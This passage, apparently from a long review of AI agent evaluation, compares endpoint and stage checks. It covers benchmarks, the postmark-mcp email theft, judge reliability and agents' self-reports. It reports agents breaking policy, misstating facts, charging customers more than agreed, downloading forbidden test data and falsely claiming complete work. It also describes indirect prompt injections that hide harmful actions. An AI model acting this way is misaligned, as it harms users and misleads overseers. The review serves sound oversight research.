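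A reader cannot see this in the paper. Suppose a system trains 20 models that are all right 70% of the time, and tests each on 1,000 examples. Chance typically moves a score by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. If the models' chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average, and the system writes its paper about that model. The score is a real measurement, the code reproduces it exactly, and every sentence in the paper may be true. A paper about a single model that really is right 72.7% of the time would look the same. A reader would need the other 19 results to tell the two cases apart, and the paper omits them.

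Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to find the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects, half of them affected. The model was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For post-hoc selection, it caught 67% of the affected projects with the full record, up from 32% with the paper alone. Even with the full record, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

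Part of the contrast may come from the design of the test. Leakage and misuse of measures were rare in the systems' real work, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand. They describe editing the code and logs to add leakage, but don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, no reader could have found the fault there. The result for post-hoc selection is in the same direction and, as far as their description shows, doesn't have this problem.

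Other faults were detectable in the finished paper by a reader with the right knowledge. In one test, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the data, which limits a model's legitimate score to about 80% or 70%. Four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported 97% or more. The system had often used a sample of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Anyone who knew about the flipped labels could have rejected those four results from the scores alone. A reader could also expose post-hoc selection by testing the winning model on new data, where it would score about 70%. Both are endpoint checks, but they require information that is not in the paper.

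### What later audits found in the record

Nobody seems to have repeated Luo and colleagues' audit exactly, but several studies from 2026 address the same question in other ways. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined 188 collections of code and results that research agents had released with their reports. They could not verify 92 of them, mostly because data or trained models were missing. Thirty-three of the remaining 96 reproduced the numbers in the report, but in eight of these the code did not do what the report described. According to one report, the improvement came from a particular statistical technique, but the code used a different one.

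A reader who reran the code and compared the numbers would have passed all eight. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a similar case in which the error occurred earlier in the pipeline. Recalculating a table from saved results gave the published values, but the code that generated those results used a different threshold from the one in the paper. *Beyond Execution* (2026) proposes a remedy similar to a stage check. An auditing program writes down the experimental protocol before the agent starts and compares the agent's work with it as the agent proceeds.

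Access to the code helps only if the checker can use it well. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator and tested it on 30 pieces of research into how language models work internally. It agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time when it could run the code, but only about 45% of the time on average when it could just read the report, or could read the code but not run it. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one judged each piece. Shen and colleagues also adapted Luo and colleagues' method to their own collection. It found every faulty case but was right only 31% of the time, which works out to 94 alarms in 96 cases.

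Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, report the largest benefit from a full trace. They took 50 claims from the reports of each of three research systems, altered 25 of each 50 to make them false, and asked AI auditors to find the false ones. They scored the auditors by F1, which is 1 when an auditor flags every false claim and no true one. Their best auditor scored between 0.14 and 0.32 when given only the reports. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably missed most of the false ones. It scored 0.965 when given the trace from Queen and colleagues' own system, which files each step with its code and results.

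This test is unusually favorable to the trace because Queen and colleagues changed the claims after the research was over, so the trace always held the correct value. If an agent had misread its data at the start, the trace and the report would contain the same error. In a small trial with people, four reviewers who had the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors in an hour. Four others, who had the trace and an AI assistant to search it, found an average of 3.50, but it is unclear which of the two helped.

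Queen and colleagues' most convincing example is an error that nobody planted. While building a model to predict the effects of mutations, their agent downloaded the test data from the internet, against instructions. An auditor traced the data in the model back to the download and the round of work when it happened. Queen and colleagues then restored the state from before that round and reran the rest with tighter controls. A high score on the same test data would not have revealed the problem.

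Traces of other agents also contain evidence that never reaches the final answer. In one failed run that Wang and colleagues examined, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues also scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found 25 in which a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

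### Outputs that carry their own evidence

Supporters of the endpoint view can reply that the recipients in these studies received too little information. A report could give the source of every figure, down to the page of the filing, along with the intermediate values and the code that connects them. The recipient of the Boeing report could then open the filing, see $63.1 billion and reject the report, however many stages the error had passed through. The stages must pass the references along, but the recipient does not have to trust them to do so, because a wrong reference fails the comparison and a missing one is a reason to reject the report. The references therefore work like a certificate, but a weaker one, because correct figures do not prove that supply chains caused the rise in costs.

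*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes a strict standard for such outputs. Independent reviewers should be able to verify a claim with far less effort than it took to produce, using only the output, a structured record of where each claim came from, and the cited sources. If they have to rerun experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs, the system fails the standard. Most of the audits above would not meet it. Even the human experts in Bai and colleagues' study, who did rerun the code, needed 2.2 hours per piece of research.

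Looking back in this way is still an endpoint check if the recipient does not rely on the pipeline's own record of what it did. Opening the original filing is an endpoint check, even if the pipeline supplied the page number, and so is running the supplied code on data the recipient already holds. Reading a log entry that gives the filing's figure as $71.2 billion is not, because an agent that misreads a page will also log the misreading, and some agents report work they never did. An audit based on the trace therefore relies on the stages' own reports for everything the recipient cannot check against an outside source.

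Post-hoc selection is the hardest case for an output that carries its own evidence, because the recipient needs to know how many experiments the system ran and cannot tell from a log whether it is complete. A server that holds the test data and counts every request could supply the number, but the recipient would be relying on that part of the pipeline being secure. The recipient could also keep some test data back and try the final model on it. This is an endpoint check as long as the system cannot access the data, but Queen and colleagues' agent found its test data online.

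### A comparison on equal terms

None of these studies gives the endpoint check the same information and powers as the stage checks. A fair experiment could compare two versions of Singh and Pawar's pipeline, one that checks every handover and one that checks only the final report. Both would use the same checking program, the same filings to compare against and the same total amount of computing. Both checks could reject work and send it back with a correction, and every repeated stage would be equally likely to introduce a new error. Researchers would then run both versions again with reports that include their sources and intermediate values.

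The errors should include both natural and planted mistakes, arising at different stages. Wrong figures are the easiest errors to look up, so some of the errors should be omissions, such as a dropped warning or a selectively reported result. The main measure would be the share of accepted reports that are correct. Other measures would be the number of reports accepted, the amount of good work rejected and the computing used. About 200 accepted reports per version would usually be enough to distinguish 80% correct from 90%.

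If the endpoint check does worse than the earlier check only when reports lack their sources, passing more information along would fix the problem, and checking can stay at the end. If it does worse even with the sources attached, some evidence is lost along the way, and only a check at the earlier stage can use it. If the two checks do equally well with and without the sources, the 42-point difference in Singh and Pawar's experiment came from being able to repair errors.

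## Is a correct result enough?

Even when a check correctly confirms that the final output is right, the run may have broken a rule, leaked data or changed something nobody asked it to change. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can usually ignore such problems. They matter much more when agents handle bookings, mailboxes and payments, and researchers have begun to measure how often these agents' successful runs contain hidden problems.

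### Successes that broke the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" when the agent reaches the correct end state but commits a violation on the way. They looked for such runs in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop and another model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records and has to follow a written policy. In the cases they describe in detail, the score depended mainly on whether the database ended in the expected state.

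Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. They then used GPT-5 to search the transcripts for six kinds of violation. The table shows how the scores change if a single violation disqualifies a run.

| | Successful runs | Successful, no violation | Tasks successful in all four runs | Same, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, shop** | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
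| **Kimi, shop** | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| **Mistral, shop** | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| **GPT-5, airline** | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| **Kimi, airline** | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| **Mistral, airline** | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes therefore involved at least one violation. GPT-5 had the lowest share of these in both settings, and Mistral had the highest. In the shop, Mistral did better than Kimi on the original score but worse once violations counted.

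Each kind of violation leaves different evidence, so the next table adds what a checker would need in order to notice it.

| Violation | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaking the policy** | The agent offered a $100 certificate to a customer whose membership level did not qualify. | The agent's messages, the customer record and the policy |
| **Misstating the policy** | The agent described a 48-hour free cancellation period that does not exist. | The agent's messages and the policy |
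| **Misreporting data** | The agent said that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm. | The agent's messages and the flight schedule |
| **Words and actions that differ** | The customer agreed to a transfer to a human colleague, and the agent never made it. | The conversation and the end state |
| **Ignoring the customer's wishes** | The customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, and the agent charged $209. | The conversation before the charge |
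| **Leaving a question open** | The agent transferred a customer without answering a pending question. | The conversation |

### How much a fuller check would catch

Many of these violations are false statements that a better endpoint check could find. In the airline runs, false statements about the policy or the data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. The shares rise to 54%, 67% and 69% when mismatches between the agent's words and actions are included. Such a check could catch most of these by comparing what the agent told people with the policy, the customer's record and the end state.

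In one run, for example, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her membership as "regular", but it still described her as a Gold member in a note to an employee and requested an exception. The run counted as a success because the database had not changed. Anyone who compared the note with the customer record would have spotted the error before granting her compensation.

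The $209 charge is harder to catch. The upgrade did cost $209, and the benchmark's expected end state included it. If the customer had agreed to $209, the database would have looked the same. Even the agent's report after the upgrade gave the correct charge. The violation is visible only in the earlier conversation, where the agent quoted $69 and the customer agreed.

### Doubts about the numbers

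GPT-5 judged both its own runs and its competitors', and it scored best, so the comparison between models is less secure than the general finding. Cao and colleagues checked the judge by hand and confirmed 89% of 150 randomly chosen judgements and 94 to 95% of the 131 corrupt successes in the airline runs. Removing the false alarms would lower Mistral's airline figure only from 78% to about 74%. However, these checks covered violations that the judge had reported, so they don't show how many it missed.

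The scoring also treats every violation as equally serious. An unanswered question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized charge does, though many companies would tolerate an unanswered question. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future work. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow policies better.

The benchmark also had flaws. In one task, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the policy did not allow. GPT-5 refused and eventually offered her a new flight for $186. She accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to book the flight. The benchmark counted this as a success because the database had not changed. The endpoint check would have failed GPT-5 for booking the flight, even though the policy allowed it and the customer had accepted, because the specification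 covered only refusals and forbidden changes.

### Serving the user and an intruder in one run

An agent that follows an injected instruction can still complete the user's task, so the output the user checks may be entirely correct.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition built around this possibility, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. An attempt generally succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. Text in a fake marketing message leads the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

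Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, its reply passed the test for concealment about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Reading the final reply can therefore reveal many harmful actions, but it is a poor defence if a quarter to a half of them leave no sign there.

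AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, measures user success and attacker success separately. Each test pairs a user's task with an injected one. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), a program checks the end state and the tool calls to determine whether the injected task succeeded. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs of tasks and notes that the two measures are "not mutually exclusive".

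The benchmark's original injected tasks now rarely succeed against leading models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) also tested injected goals close to the user's request, on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn. The table gives the range of attack success rates for a single attempt across six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It counts only runs in which the agent reached the injected text.

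| Injected goal | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in advance** | 0–2.2% | 0–1.1% |
| **Close to the user's task, incorrect** | 3.4–16.4% | 6.2–17.0% |
| **Close to the user's task, harmful** | 1.4–5.7% | 2.0–10.1% |

These results mildly support the endpoint view. If the injected text makes the agent book the wrong date, a user who knows the right date can reject the result. The attacks that now work least often are mostly those with a separate goal, which can leave the user's result intact. However, low success rates on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of safety against an attacker who adapts. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks, tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind a filter that stopped every standard attack. The generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

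Attacks also succeed more often when the user leaves more decisions to the agent. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action open and in 13.9% when the request was fully specified. Open requests are also the hardest to check afterwards. If the manager asks the agent to do whatever an email requires, a checker has no independent statement of which actions were right.

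None of these rates measures how often the user's task and the attack both succeeded. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents against two sets of attacks, and on average both succeeded in 30.1% of runs in one set and 19.6% in the other. Someone who has a correct result would want to know how often attacks succeed in runs that complete the user's task. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) calculates this rate and describes it as still substantial.

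### The email package

In September 2025 the same thing happened outside the laboratory, and nobody had to manipulate a model. A developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which imitated its name.

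Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised, according to Koi Security, the firm that found the problem. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the package became malicious in that version and took email data this way. Postmark says the developer "built trust over 15 versions", but The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, only two days later.

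The package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have leaked, but Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that the estimate is based on download counts and that the true number is unknown and may be smaller. The developer deleted the package from npm after hearing from Koi. Copies that companies had already installed kept working, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*.

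Every email could arrive with the right text at the right address, and its recipient could not see the blind copy. The agent asked for an ordinary email and the tool added the extra address afterwards, so the agent's part of the trace would also have looked normal. A stage check on the agent's request would have passed.

But the email logs did contain evidence, and The Hacker News advised users to search them for blind copies to the developer's domain. Comparing the mail service's log with the list of intended recipients would have exposed the theft at the first email, but would not have stopped that email. The company could also have blocked unapproved recipients in advance, a kind of limit that supporters of securing the pipeline recommend.

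### Checking the whole end state

As the log search suggests, the best defense of the endpoint view is to check the whole end state, not only the final output. Some tests of agents check much less. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its own tests confirm only that the requested state exists, so an agent that creates the requested record twice still passes. The paper therefore includes a separate audit of the agents' requests. On 12 tasks, one type of agent's most common change was to create a script that could run any code on the server with the privileges of the agent's account.

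AppWorld, a benchmark from 2024, looks for unwanted changes too. It examines the state of its simulated apps to establish whether the agent completed the task and whether anything else changed, as Li, Lu and colleagues explain in *DelegateEval* (2026). A check of this kind can be stated precisely. Let D be the set of all differences between the state before the run and the state after it, R the changes the task requires, and P the changes it permits. The run passes if

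R ⊆ D ⊆ P,

which means that every required change happened and every change that happened was permitted. For the invoice, R contains one payment of €1,840 to the supplier's account and one ledger entry. P might also allow a confirmation email to the supplier. A second payment is in D but not in P, so the run fails, even though nobody had to think of double payments in particular.

Other benchmarks use versions of the same idea. *ComplexMCP* (2026) counts the settings an agent changed that should have stayed the same. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes the user has authorized for each task in email, calendar and ticket systems. It also records whether an unauthorized change is visible outside the workspace, since a wrong calendar entry is easier to correct than an email sent to a client.

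*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with the correct one in 507 simulated business cases. The agent may take any route, but duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones count against it. But the benchmark also checks requirements that the database alone cannot confirm, and a run has to pass all of these checks.

The comparison rejects legitimate work, like the new flight in τ-bench, if P is too narrow, and lets harmful changes through if P is too broad. It is also easier to make in a simulation, where the designers have the whole state in one place. A real company's payments, emails and files are in different systems, some of which belong to other firms.

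On the open web, there may be no database to compare. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a checker for agents that use websites. The checker writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did, but the researchers found that such criteria cannot list every way a task can go wrong. For example, an agent sent to buy a product might also buy a warranty. The checker therefore goes through the whole run again to look for actions that nobody requested, so it audits the trace as well as the result.

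### What the end state does not show

Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and in their model only writing changes the database. An agent that opens a salary file without permission normally leaves it unchanged. If the agent sends the contents to someone else, the important change is on that person's computer, where the company can't look. A log of every file opened and every message sent would reveal both actions if the agent could not alter it. The log could count as part of the end state, but the company has to set it up before the run, and doing so is already a way of securing the pipeline.

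Comparing the system's state before and after a run also misses changes that the agent reverses. An agent could give itself access to a folder, copy the contents and remove the access again, and the two states would match. An audit of each request, like the one in *Terminal Agents*, could find this because it does not depend on the system's final state.

Checking the final result also catches a duplicate payment or a leaked email only after it has happened. For some tasks, a company can avoid this by letting the agent work on a copy of its records and applying the changes to the originals only after the check. This works for code and ledger entries, but not for a negotiation with a supplier, where each message goes to a real person and the next step depends on the reply.

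The most fundamental problem is that some duties are about the procedure itself, so the same end state can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how it came about. In another τ-bench run, a customer asked for a refund to a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, and Kimi put $414 on the customer's gift card without asking. The end state was right because the gift card was the benchmark's expected payment method, but the customer had not agreed to it. Similarly, a company may require two people to approve any large payment. An agent that pays the right supplier the right amount with only one approval breaks that rule, even though the bank balance is correct.

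The endpoint view can partly handle this case too, because the recipient can require evidence of the procedure as part of the output, such as a signed approval that names the amount and the account and is dated before the payment. This would work like a certificate, as long as the agent could not produce the signature itself. The approval has to be specific. A record that the customer had agreed to "an upgrade" would have let the $209 charge pass, but a record that he had agreed to $69 would have exposed it. Some duties leave no such record, and no later document can make up for violating them. For example, one τ-bench customer said they did not want to be transferred to another agent under any circumstances, and GPT-5 tried to transfer them anyway.

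A missing step can matter even when the result is right, because such steps often exist where nobody can judge the result afterwards. Suppose an agent changes a customer's address without confirming the caller's identity. The database record looks equally valid whether the caller was the customer or a thief. Only the identity check could have distinguished the two cases, so if the new address is correct, that is partly luck.

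An agent can also follow every rule and still not get a result. Rosset and colleagues score the process and the outcome separately, so an agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login page gets full marks for the process and fails on the outcome. A company that checked only the process would accept such a run even though the task was not done.

### Which tasks a correct result settles

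The recipient can use a correct result, but the run that produced it may still have been unacceptable, often to someone else, such as the company that operates the agent or the customer whose data it read. A complete check of the result is enough only if the run could not have affected anything except its output. A calculation, a proof or a draft meets this condition if the agent works in a closed environment without confidential material, and then it doesn't matter how the agent reached the result.

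Some tasks change records that a company can compare in full and restore, such as a copy of its code or its ledger. For these tasks, a check of the result must cover the whole end state. This check covers most of what matters, provided that no consent or approval rules apply and the agent cannot send data out.

A correct result is not enough when an agent reads personal or confidential data, writes to outsiders, spends money or acts on someone's consent. Many office pipelines do several of these things. A company can reduce the problem by dividing the work. If an invoice agent only prepares the payment, a manager can check the amount, the account and the approvals and catch mistakes before any money moves. The agent could still leak the supplier file while preparing the payment, so the company also has to control what the agent can read and where it can send data.

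## Can the check itself be trusted?

When a pipeline fails more often, a larger share of the outputs that pass the same check are wrong. In the ten-stage example, where 60% of runs succeed, a check that catches 80% of wrong outputs leaves about 88% of accepted outputs right. If only 10% of runs succeeded, the check would accept 100 right outputs and 180 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so only about 36% of accepted outputs would be right.

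### Running the pipeline until something passes

A company with such a weak pipeline might rerun it until an output passes. If a run is right with probability p, and the check accepts an output with probability s and never rejects a right one, then the first accepted output is right with probability

p + (1 − s)p + (1 − s)²p + … = p/s.

Here that is 0.1/0.28, or about 36% again. Reruns produce more accepted outputs, but the mix of right and wrong stays the same.

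| Attempts allowed | Right output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| **3** | 22% | 40% | 37% |
| **10** | 34% | 62% | 4% |
| **Unlimited** | 36% | 64% | 0% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version of this formula, which also covers checks that reject some correct outputs, and calls the limit the "precision ceiling".

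In practice, reruns can lower the share of accepted outputs that are right, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a run succeeds 90% of the time on half of 1,000 invoices and 10% of the time on the rest. After one attempt at each, the check accepts 600 outputs, of which 500 (83%) are right. If the company reruns the rejected invoices until they all pass, it gets another 400 outputs, but only about 168 are right. The overall share drops to 67%, because most of the reruns go to the hard invoices.

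Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They had models write many solutions to short programming tasks, accepted those that passed the tasks' original tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on them. The more attempts a model had, the more often its final solution was wrong. Solutions that passed the original tests were also wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because GPT-4o's first attempt was right more often than their passing solutions were.

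Stroebl and colleagues also account for the harm done by wrong outputs. If a right output gains 1 and a wrong one loses c, accepting outputs is worthwhile only when more than c/(1 + c) of them are right. With c = 4, the threshold is 80%. The first attempts in the invoice example exceed it, but the reruns, at 42%, do not. At this value of c, the best number of attempts in their main tests was five or fewer, even though they treated computing as free. The models are old and the tasks were all programming, but the ceiling applies to any check that sometimes passes wrong work, with proof checkers the main exception.

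*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in mathematical reasoning. The more attempts a model needed before an answer passed, the more likely human experts were to find that answer wrong, and model judges underestimated the problem. It therefore helps the recipient to know how many attempts an answer took. For example, an invoice summary that passed on the ninth try deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

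### Better models make errors that are harder to catch

The share of errors a check catches also depends on which model did the work. Iyengar compared 17 models on one set of programming tasks. In that comparison, 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, while 31% of those from GPT-4o did.

This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, because they measured the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. With Iyengar's rates, about 3% of the strong model's accepted solutions are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The strong model is still the better choice, even though each of its mistakes is about 20 times as likely to pass the tests as one of the weak model's.

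A company that upgrades its model therefore cannot assume that the check still catches 80% of errors. For checks that give a score, resetting the pass mark may be enough. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models passed wrong answers from the stronger of two models more often than wrong answers from the weaker one. When Iyengar adjusted the marks so that right answers from both models passed equally often, only 9 of the 19 did.

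### The agent's own report

The easiest check is to ask the agent whether it did the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested how far such reports can be trusted. It gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each set of files was small enough for the models to read at once and contained one to four planted defects. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file.

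Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent misled the user, usually by claiming a complete review and otherwise by not mentioning the unread files. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

An agent's claim of full review is also unreliable. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a full review in another 409. Even if all 366 complete runs ended with such a claim, only 47% of the claims would be true.

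Runs with a false claim missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Most of the difference probably comes from unread files, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and only 1.8% of the others. The claim itself does not cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

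Delegating to other agents improved the reviews more than the reports about them. Smyth and colleagues required or prohibited delegation in a further 1,200 runs with six of the models. Delegation raised the share of runs that covered every file. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the final report did not mention the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. They also used a model to judge what each report claimed. But the record of opened files came from the tool calls, so an operator could automatically compare each report with that record and reject any report that lists an unopened file.

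### Reports on real programming work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from conversations between developers and agents. It found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or that the agent's records did not support.

In a separate analysis of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the agent's work had achieved. In two cases, the agent had run real checks, but they did not support its claim. One agent combined two versions of a program, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change the developer had asked for never arrived. Another agent reported that a new version was running and healthy, but it had relied on a health check of the old version.

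Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that compares each claim in a report with the trace. They tested it on 2,356 claims against a baseline that simply prompted the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims.

| | Unfaithful claims caught | Flagged claims that were unfaithful | Unflagged claims that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 59.7% | 78.8% | 9.8% |
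| **FaithDetector** | 87.0% | 90.9% | 3.3% |

These rates imply that about a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful, and that a reader who relied only on unflagged claims would see far fewer false ones. But like any audit based on the trace, the detector cannot find an error that the trace repeats. Yang and colleagues also left out claims that the records could not settle, which are presumably among the hardest for a recipient to judge.

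### The agent's own tests

Agents can also test their work before they report on it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. For each run, the researchers found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state in a fresh environment, and ran the benchmark's official test on it to compare the result with the agent's own verdict.

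The agents checked their first solution in 99.53% of runs, but they detected only 61.43% of the wrong ones. When they reported an error, it was real 92.65% of the time, but when they reported none, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time. They repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected, so they found and fixed only about 30% of wrong first solutions.

A pass from these checks is weak evidence mainly because most first solutions were wrong. The averages imply that about 31% were right, and a pass raised the chance that a solution was right to roughly 52%. If 60% of first solutions had been right, a pass from the same checks would have raised that chance to about 78%. Self-checking is still worth the effort, since the share of right solutions rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run.

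Some of the missed errors probably come from misunderstanding the task. An agent that misreads an invoice total as excluding tax will calculate the wrong amount and then write a test that checks for the same wrong amount. Running that test more often doesn't help, because it is based on the same misunderstanding.

### A second model as judge

A separate model can judge the work instead. It may not share the agent's misunderstanding, and it can handle tasks for which nobody has written a test. Researchers usually measure such judges by their agreement with people. Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier, their checker for web agents, on 106 runs labelled by outside annotators. Its agreement with the annotators on whether a task succeeded was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.53 to 0.57, so the checker agreed with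 them about as well as another person would.

The recipient can't tell from agreement how many accepted runs are right. The table compares the Universal Verifier with two older judges on these 106 runs and on 140 runs that Rosset and colleagues' own annotators labelled. The last column is an approximation calculated from the published rates.

| | Wrong runs accepted | Right runs rejected | Accepted runs that are right |
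|---|---|---|---|
| **WebVoyager's judge, 140 runs** | 45% | 24% | 70% |
| **WebJudge, 140 runs** | 22% | 33% | 81% |
| **Universal Verifier, 140 runs** | 1% | 32% | 99% |
| **WebVoyager's judge, 106 runs** | 60% | 12% | 22% |
| **WebJudge, 106 runs** | 40% | 12% | 30% |
| **Universal Verifier, 106 runs** | 8% | 31% | 62% |

The Universal Verifier is clearly the best of the three at avoiding false acceptances, though it rejects nearly a third of successful runs. Although it wrongly accepted only 8% of the failed runs in the outside set, nearly four in ten of the runs it accepted there were failures, because the agent had succeeded on just 16% or so of the tasks. The outside set is the fairer test because Rosset and colleagues used the other 140 runs to develop the checker.

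Giving the older judges a newer model, GPT-5.2, did not bring them level with the Universal Verifier. On the 140 runs, the newer model cut false acceptances by WebVoyager's judge from 45% to 10% but raised its rejections of successful runs from 24% to 44%. Much of the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from how it selects evidence. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the best matches, so it is less likely to miss a brief but important change on the screen.

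The choice of judge can change how capable an agent appears. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge counted 90.6% of GPT-5's runs as successes, while the Universal Verifier counted 71.0%.

### Why more judges may not help

A company could ask several judges and follow the majority if one judge is unreliable. If each judge accepts 20% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine accepts about 2%.

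Suppose instead that a fifth of the wrong outputs are convincing and fool each judge 80% of the time, and the rest fool each judge 5% of the time. A single judge still accepts 20% of wrong outputs on average. A majority of nine accepts 19.6%, because nearly every convincing error gets through. Voting filters out mistakes that judges make at random, but not those that most of them share.

Model judges can accept the same wrong answers, and voting doesn't always correct this. Iyengar had eight model judges check 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and for a third of these answers, at least six of the judges accepted the answer. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, voting reduced that share by a quarter, so a company would have to test whether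 voting helps on its own tasks.

Asking the same judge repeatedly has a similar limit. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 assessments by one judge raised its accuracy from 74.7% to only 77.5%, because the judge's biases on hard examples persisted across assessments.

Using models from different companies helps less than you might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong. Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did more accurate models. If that pattern holds, two leading models will often miss the same error, even if they come from different companies.

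*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models chose the right answer. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, any two would have agreed only a third of the time.

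How often two models make the same mistake depends on the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers from pairs of models on hard science questions. When at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer in 2.1% of comparisons for one pair and 46.5% for another. A company can therefore look for a judge whose errors differ from those of the model doing the work, but it has to measure the difference, because choosing a model from another developer doesn't guarantee it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared and gave with high confidence, though its sample was too small to show how common they are.

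### Fixed test suites

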